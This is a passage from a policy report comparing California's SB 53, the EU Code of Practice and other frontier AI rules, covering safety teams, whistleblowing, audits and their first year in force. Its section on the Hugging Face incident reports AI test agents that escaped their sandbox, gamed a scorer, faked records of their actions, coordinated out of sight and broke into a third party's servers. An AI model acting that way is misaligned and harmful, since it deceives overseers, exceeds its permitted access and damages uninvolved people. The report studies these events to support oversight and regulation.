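5. external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, "if available"

The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be good enough. A board committee oversees risk, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither research nor products, monitors those risks, and somebody else assures the board that the whole system works.

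Measure 8.2 requires that the people with these responsibilities have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and enough independence for risk assessors to reach unbiased conclusions. These are sensible, but they are only examples, and a regulator would find them much harder to check than whether a company ran a test.

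Outside experts have a bigger role than in California, where a company need only describe its approach to using them and disclose how far it used them. Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff. A company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, such as one that has already gone through the full process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give independent evaluators free access, and the evaluators can normally publish their findings after at most 30 business days.

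The company must also send an unredacted report on each model to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time of release. It must file a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. The two-day deadline applies to serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. Measure 9.2 calls for an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Probably only the people who built and tested the system could write that analysis.

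### Who could do the work

The table sorts the main duties by who could carry them out. Section numbers beginning with 22757 refer to SB 53, and references to measures and appendices are to the Code.

| Needs in-house experts | Outsiders could do it | Needs a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models during training and before internal use (22757.12(a)(4) and (10); Measure 1.2) | Testing a finished model before release, given enough access (22757.12(a)(5); Appendix 3.5) | Judging whether a framework or model report satisfies the law |
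| Building and repairing safeguards (22757.12(a)(3); Measure 5.1) | Trying to break the safeguards and the security (Appendices 3.5 and 4.5) | Receiving incident reports and passing on warnings (22757.13; Measure 9.3) |
| Noticing incidents in the company's own systems and explaining them (22757.12(a)(8); Measure 9.2) | Drafting the framework and the public reports (22757.12(a) and (c); Measure 10.2) | Following up whistleblowers' reports (Labor Code 1107.1) |
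| Advising executives on whether to release (22757.12(a)(4); Measure 4.2) | Auditing whether the company followed its framework (22757.12(a)(9); Measure 8.1) | Seeking penalties (22757.15) |

The middle column could grow if more outside evaluators had good access. Internal teams would then matter less to testing, but they would still matter to everything in the first column. An outside tester can discover that a filter fails, but somebody with access to the company's code has to fix it.

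Public authorities need experts too, and they recruit from the same small pool. In a statement published with the Code, its chairs asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people for the AI Act as a whole. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it had hired technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with unusually high pay for a government body. Company safety teams therefore help a mandate by training people whom regulators could employ, but they also bid up those people's pay, which makes it harder for regulators to hire them.

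### Complying on paper

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a frontier model and employs a lawyer but no safety staff. To comply with SB 53, the lawyer could start from a template such as *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It shows what a hypothetical developer might publish, and draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR presumably wrote it for companies that intend to do the work, but a less serious company could keep the headings and weaken the content under them.

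In the resulting framework, the company might promise to compare each model's scores on public tests with thresholds it considers appropriate, consult outside experts where useful, and have a committee of executives review the results. Before a release, an engineer runs the public tests in an afternoon. The lawyer summarises the scores in a transparency report and truthfully states that no outside evaluator took part. Once a year, on a schedule the lawyer has given the OES, the company sends a page about the risks of internal use, and the company reports no incidents because nobody is looking for them.

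The company would have all the required documents, and everything in them might be true. The attorney general could argue that such a framework doesn't describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and a court might agree. But SB 53 sets no minimum number of tests, staff or hours, so the argument would be about how much detail "describes" requires. The case against the company would be clearer if it had promised something specific and not done it, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise as little as possible.

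The Code would be much harder to satisfy this way. An afternoon of public tests isn't the "state-of-the-art" evaluation that Measure 3.2 requires, and the measure also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under Measure 7.3, the company has to send the AI Office all the relevant results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access and resources its internal testers had. Appendix 3.5 requires outside tests on top of internal ones, so the company couldn't contract out all the testing and would have to hire internal testers or lie to the AI Office about having them.

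The company would still have some room to cheat. It could make its general counsel the executive who monitors risk, since lawyers don't run research or products. It could search half-heartedly for an outside evaluator and report that it had found nobody suitable. Or it could claim that its model was similarly safe to an older one, though not honestly if its model scored higher on the relevant benchmarks. These tricks would work only if the officials who read the report missed them, which is a good reason to take the chairs' request for more staff seriously. A company could also refuse to sign the Code and try to show that it complied with the AI Act in some other way.

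So the Code comes close to legally requiring companies that sign it to have a safety team. SB 53 does not require one, but a company that wants to do what the law intends will need one in practice.

### Safety staff as a source of information

SB 53 also uses what safety staff know. The state can't watch a company's tests, so the law gives two levels of protection to some of the people who can.

The lower level covers all employees. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, bars employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53. SB 53 didn't need to change this, but it created new violations to report. An accountant who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework, or concealed an incident, can now tell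 the attorney general with legal protection.

The higher level of protection covers only "covered employees", whom the law defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. For example, if an evaluator found that a model would give a terrorist real help with a pathogen, and executives fully followed their framework but released it anyway, the evaluator would be protected in warning the attorney general or a federal authority. A product engineer who knew the same thing would not clearly have that protection, because the company had broken no law.

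Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every month, the company must update the person who made a report, and every quarter it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. If an employee sues over retaliation, such as a dismissal, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

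It is unclear exactly which employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, points out that the definition could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also include only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, but an employee has to choose whether to report before then. The analysis suggests that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. On either reading, protection depends on how the company assigns its work, and a company that made nobody responsible for these risks would have few or no covered employees.

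The clearest gap is the lack of protection for contractors. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill protected them as well as employees, but the final one doesn't. Institute for Law & AI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for adversarial testing and safety evaluations, so some of the people most likely to find a danger have no special right to report it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that consultants and external auditors are also left out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to California's broad definition of "employee" and its rules on joint employers. A contractor who worked full-time for one developer might therefore persuade a court that they count as an employee,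 though few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi argued that if too many people have these protections, more of them will misuse them, and that companies had a legitimate worry about trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets seems overstated. The law protects reports to the authorities and to people within the company, not to newspapers, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Including contractors would have added possible informants without giving any of them a new right to publish secrets.

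Critics also object to how severe a danger must be before reporting it is protected. A risk of 49 deaths falls short of the definition, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, and so might hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The San Francisco Public Press went further and listed people who speak up before harm occurs as unprotected, but that is wrong for covered employees. The text protects reports of a danger arising from a risk, and a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. Still, an evaluator would need reasonable grounds to think the danger was both specific and very large, and test results are often ambiguous.

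It is also unclear what the state would do with a good report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a large developer would have more to fear from the employee's lawsuit. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should at least show whether anyone is using the system.

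The Code relies on staff in a similar way but gives them less legal protection of its own. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired through work for the company. That wording could include contractors, but it is an example of good practice, not a right workers can enforce. EU whistleblower law applies separately. The Code's chairs thought legal gaps remained and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

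### Who sets the standard

The most serious complaint about SB 53 is that each company writes the rules it has to obey. It chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and no official has to approve them. It can also weaken them later, because section 22757.12(b) requires only that it publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company finds that its new model exceeds a threshold, it can raise the threshold, explain why and release the model without breaking the framework.

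The penalties give companies another reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promises ten specific tests can be fined for skipping one, but it is hard to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing." Lawyers therefore have a reason to argue with safety staff over every precise commitment in the framework. Vague promises also reduce the protection for ordinary employees, who can safely report only violations. If the framework never promised a test, an engineer who knows that it didn't happen has no violation to report.

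Supporters of the law reply that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write a good fixed standard, and that a published promise is much better than none. Legislators noted in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers already published frameworks, but that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. They wanted a "robust and transparent evidence environment" that would draw on industry expertise and recognise leading safety practices. On this view, SB 53 makes companies publish their methods so that they can be compared, and stricter rules can follow once it is clear which work. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the law as a critical first step. Schuett and colleagues gave similar reasons for starting with principles.

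This is a decent defence of starting with disclosure, because publication makes it embarrassing to weaken a promise and the ban on misleading statements gives published promises some legal force. It is a weaker defence of leaving the law as it is. The companies produce nearly all the evidence, and they may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of who and what the law covers. No agency is responsible for turning good practice into a minimum standard, so that would take another bill.

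The Code deals with the problem better, at least in its wording. Companies still write their own frameworks, but these must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. If one company develops a much better test for dangerous biology, the others can't simply keep the old one. But somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and the people best placed to know mostly work for the companies.

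### Auditors inside and outside the company

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that AI companies should give their boards their own source of information by adopting the "three lines" model common in banks and other large listed companies. Under this model, the people who build and sell products are responsible for the risks they create. Risk specialists support and challenge them, which is roughly what a safety team does. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to the chief executive.

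The case for internal audit is that outside directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If the chief risk officer reports that a model's risk is low, a chief auditor can tell the board that the method behind that estimate is flawed. At an AI company, auditors might ask why the safety team didn't test for a certain capability, sit in on the meetings where staff interpret test results, and check whether the company follows its framework. They could also be a contact for whistleblowers who don't trust management.

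Schuett acknowledged that executives can informally influence auditors who are independent on paper, that the extra checks may delay releases, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Studies of other companies have linked internal audit to stronger financial performance and better fraud prevention, but finding a fraudulent invoice takes different skills from finding a flaw in a test for deception. Schuett concluded that adopting internal audit shouldn't be left up to companies and that regulation might have to require it. The Code has since gone part of the way, because the arrangement it presumes adequate under Measure 8.1 includes an internal audit function "or equivalent". SB 53 requires only a description of internal governance.

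An internal auditor still works for the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent outside auditors with access to confidential information, on the grounds that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells.

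Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The proposal cites the evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits of this kind. At the second level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

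Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems that good internal teams miss. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before several releases, and that the developers then fixed them. But the developers had volunteered for those tests, and a company with something to hide might not. Most outside evaluators have no more access than an ordinary customer, and those with more usually work under confidential contracts that let the company influence the timing, the scope and what becomes public. Brundage and colleagues proposed rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and a body to audit the auditors. Their argument may still be right, but some contributors to the paper work for organisations that could carry out such audits.

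The yearly audits in the Illinois law put part of the idea into practice. They begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, and check whether large developers comply with the section on safety frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reporting to outside verification. However, the auditors will check each company against its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) makes clear. Such an audit can expose a company that breaks its promises, but the company in the example above could pass because it promised almost nothing.

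Brundage and colleagues state explicitly that auditing complements internal safety work and regulation and replaces neither. An audit needs a meaningful standard, set outside the audit, and something to examine. At a company with a good safety team, an auditor can read the team's test records, question the people who ran the tests and compare their warnings with what the executives decided. A company without such a team would have few records and nobody to question, so the auditor would have to do the testing from scratch or report that little had been done.

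## How the rules worked in their first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By early December, California did not appear to have penalised any company under it, and state officials had concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the year's best-known AI accident. The law led companies to publish more about their safety work, but it is harder to tell how much it changed that work.

### Five companies before and after

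OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, although some may have written theirs expecting a law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, the earliest dating from September 2023.

SB 53 did produce a second set of documents. Two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it follows under the European Code, while the older Preparedness Framework still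 covers practices that go beyond the law. The new document has a section on harmful manipulation, presumably because the Code requires companies to assess it. OpenAI admits there that it is still in the early stages of working out how to do so.

A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy is probably much harder for the attorney general to enforce than one in its SB 53 framework, unless the company makes a misleading statement about it. A cautious company can therefore put the minimum in the framework and its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where it can drop them with less legal risk.

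Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had gone from committing to a pause to considering one, depending on its competitors. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon such commitments "quietly". The changes were public, and Axios covered them in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but SB 53 doesn't stop companies from abandoning their commitments publicly.

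The index is the newest independent rating of the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. For safety frameworks, they looked at how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. The table compares their grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out just before SB 53 took effect.

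| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | What reviewers criticised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Pausing now depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Unclear who can stop a release; no outside audit |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Undisclosed thresholds; no board power over releases |
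| xAI | D+ | D | No defined decision-maker or oversight body |

Two companies' grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. No grade moved by more than one step on the scale, and steps are only 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. If five reviewers grade a company and one of them changes a C to a B, the average moves by 0.2 points. The panel also gained a new member between the two editions.

Even big changes would be hard to attribute to SB 53. The European Code arrived at almost the same time, and OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both. Companies had known the content of SB 53 since September 2025, so the December grades may already reflect it. Models also became much more capable during these months, which gave companies reason to revise their frameworks with or without a law. There is also no good comparison group, because the law covers nearly all the leading American developers, and Chinese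 developers work under a very different legal system.

The grades are also mostly about documents. The institute says it can't check companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. One member of its panel is the president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, so the panel isn't neutral about regulation.

xAI is the nearest real case to the company in the earlier example that complied only on paper. Reviewers found some useful thresholds in its framework, but no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. In their view this made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers may have missed work that it doesn't publicise. If they are right, though, a framework did little at a company without the people to carry it out, which is what one would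 expect if teams and mandates are complements in producing safety.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first widely noticed public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below the one Astra later reached. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model was that capable.

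The Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken the law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for a long time. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

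No penalty or official finding appears to have followed. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project couldn't take the question to court itself. The case fits the worry that companies benefit from vague drafting when a law is based on their own promises. OpenAI may well have meant what it said it meant, but it was interpreting its own unclear sentence, and nobody with authority publicly gave a different reading.

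*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case it depended on OpenAI's own safety staff, who had written down both the rule and the model's classification, so outsiders could compare the two. The watchdog would have had much less evidence against a company that had no safety team or never labelled the model "High". Good safety teams therefore help enforcement, but relying on their labels also gives executives a reason to prefer lower ones.

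### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish without human direction. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to measure their maximum capabilities.

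The models ran as agents, separate copies that each worked on a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat rather than give up. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a place to leave one another messages and began to cooperate. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have been looking for clues about how the test was scored.

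People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, staff traced the alert to agents on the message board, and the people on call decided the test could continue.

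In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team fixed and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI says the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the messages. The company restarted its tests, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on July 16. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's own security alerts led its staff to the agents only on July 19. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role a day later.

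By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI said the episode did not affect its customers' data.

### What the staff knew and what they could do

The incident weakens the case for relying on internal teams alone. OpenAI had capable people and tools, including automated monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used these monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the system it was running in August, which may have been better than the one it had in July.

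The larger failure was that information didn't reach the people who needed it. The group that handled the crash in July didn't know about the message board that another group had seen in May. The company's summary says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its longer technical report says only that they "could have". OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

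On June 27 the people on call apparently had the power to stop the test and judged that they didn't need to, so this wasn't a case of executives overruling safety staff. Covino and colleagues mention press reports that people had warned OpenAI about its training approach. In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that people there had worried about cheating models breaking through their infrastructure, and that this was one reason for leaving to found a security company. It is not publicly known what OpenAI's leadership did with such warnings.

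A wider reporting duty might have helped. If SB 53 had required companies to report any unauthorised internet access by a frontier model within 15 days, someone at OpenAI would have had to write up the May episode by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the attack. Somebody who learned of the message board through that report might have stopped the tests. But the duty might also have failed for the same reason OpenAI's own process did, since a team that didn't alert the security leaders might not have alerted the lawyers either.

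### Whether OpenAI had to report it

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm to people or catastrophic damage, and nobody suggests that either occurred here. The dispute is about the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer.

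*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divided this category into three conditions, all of which must hold.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena saw an argument on each side, because the public account didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, strengthens the case that they did. Agents had researched how to alter or delete records of their own actions, and METR found successful faking, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. However, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which a court might not regard as part of OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

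The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skill on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The state's position is easiest to defend on this condition. Yet OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible, which seems to describe an increased risk.

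The state's reading is reasonable but open to challenge, and it shows how narrow the category is. A company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials need the report to find those things out. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The agency has a fair concern about receiving too many trivial reports, but an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company isn't trivial.

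A mandatory report might not have added much in this case. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI disclosed the incident within two days of the alert, well inside the law's deadline, and later published a long technical account. This favours voluntary disclosure, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for whoever was responsible, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than a company whose models had escaped without outsiders noticing.

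Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, but only in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company hadn't disclosed. Nobody outside the companies knows how many more cases there have been, so a law triggered only by deaths or proven deception leaves the public dependent on what companies choose to reveal.

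### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and for inviting the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.

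But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the week in which the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text noted otherwise. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

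The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did but not why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, thought the investigators did a good job but said the report barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures". Knowing about those failures would help most in judging whether internal safety teams are enough without a mandate.

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. It admitted that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face that pressure. According to The Decoder, METR believed that a full inquiry would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search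 the training data.

Prosecutors are better placed to obtain the rest. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena. In a multistate letter in August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. Neither Alabama nor Iowa has a frontier AI law like California's, so officials there presumably have to rely on more general powers. None of these inquiries appears to have produced public findings yet. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, said in August that the law should go further.

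### Delays that no law required

Companies voluntarily slowed down in 2026, which is the strongest recent evidence that internal safety work can substitute for a mandate. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, on the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed Astra and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said these measures had imposed significant costs and delays on its research.

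Neither SB 53 nor any other American law required OpenAI to stop. The European Code might have required something similar, but only if OpenAI itself had judged the risks unacceptable. To order a pause, an official would have needed to know which training runs were dangerous and which fixes would be enough, and OpenAI's staff were far better placed to work that out. They acted within weeks, faster than most regulators could have.

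The pause also came after a public accident, while prosecutors and members of Congress were asking questions. The models of voluntary restraint described earlier predict that companies will hold back when the threat of regulation is high, so the episode fits them at least as well as it fits the idea that safety staff are enough. The pause was also short for Astra, the most commercially important model, which OpenAI released on September 3, about six and a half weeks after it discovered what its agents had done.

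Anthropic's delay is a cleaner example because no accident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

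Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model the pace of AI development, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks that Anthropic waits. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors don't stop.

The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that could be badly wrong, and it leaves out some of the benefits Anthropic hopes for. If the company uses six weeks to protect its next model from theft, or to find a flaw in how it trains models to behave, the benefit could be large even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. But the estimate shows how little one company can do about the speed of the whole field. A rule that made every leading developer wait would probably postpone those capabilities much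 more per week of delay, and Anthropic would fall less far behind its competitors by following it. A voluntary delay therefore looks like a poor substitute for a mandate as a way to slow the field, even when a company with a serious safety team carries it out in good faith.

### The people who check

A mandate also needs officials who can tell good safety work from bad. In California, that job falls mainly to the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. Both have many other duties. Snow, who gave the state's view of the Hugging Face incident, is deputy director of the emergency office's homeland security division.

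It is hard to judge from outside how well the two offices are doing this. The Office of Emergency Services won't publish anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, so there is no public count for the first year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's reliance on disclosure, but that defence is stronger if someone in government can learn from what companies disclose.

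*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the fullest account of what California still has to settle. The report says the state must answer questions that are basic for a law ten months in force, including which companies it covers, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It also says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

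In principle, the European AI Office has more information to work with, because companies that sign the Code send it unredacted reports. The European Commission doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer in the four months since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, which is too short a period to say much about the regime. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned that the European rules and the audits in Illinois will matter only if officials enforce them rigorously. Rigorous enforcement would probably require something like the staff that the Code's chairs asked for.

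Governments could make better use of scarce experts by sharing information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU can share confidential material with other countries under an agreement, but some state laws restrict what American officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. As a result, experts in one office might never learn of a finding that alarmed experts in another.

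Whether companies reduce or increase the supply of this expertise to public bodies depends partly on the time period. In any one year, companies outbid regulators for people, but over a longer period some of the people they trained move to public bodies.

According to the author notes in the Carnegie report, six of its 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs since doing the work. Michael Chen went from Oxford to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state gained someone who had just helped write a guide to carrying out its law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, to OpenAI. The other three joined a research institute or a funder. Six job changes are too few to establish a trend, and most of these people work on policy, so their moves are weak evidence about the engineers who test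 models. But the moves do suggest that companies and regulators are recruiting from the same think tanks and universities, and that experts can be useful to the state without first working on a company's safety team.

One good hire matters far more to a state office starting from almost nothing than to OpenAI or Anthropic. But expertise would have solved only part of California's problem in 2026. Even a large team of specialists at the Office of Emergency Services would not have discovered the message board in May, because OpenAI had no clear duty to tell them about it. Specialists would have been more useful in August, when the state had to decide what the misbehavior of hundreds of agents implied about catastrophic risk. The state gave its answer before OpenAI or METR had published a full account.

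## What happened in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and aircraft manufacturers relied on their own staff to manage serious dangers long before AI companies did. A voluntary code for American chemical plants, which nobody outside the industry checked, did not measurably reduce its members' emissions. But factories in states that legally required similar planning cut their toxic releases faster than factories elsewhere. Nuclear operators, backed by a strong regulator, inspected one another, and their plants became much more reliable. Boeing employees checked the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the planes later crashed.

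Nearly every large company had safety staff, so nobody compared companies with and without them. The cases differ in who checked the staff's work and what happened when it was poor, which makes them most useful for judging how much outside rules add to an existing team.

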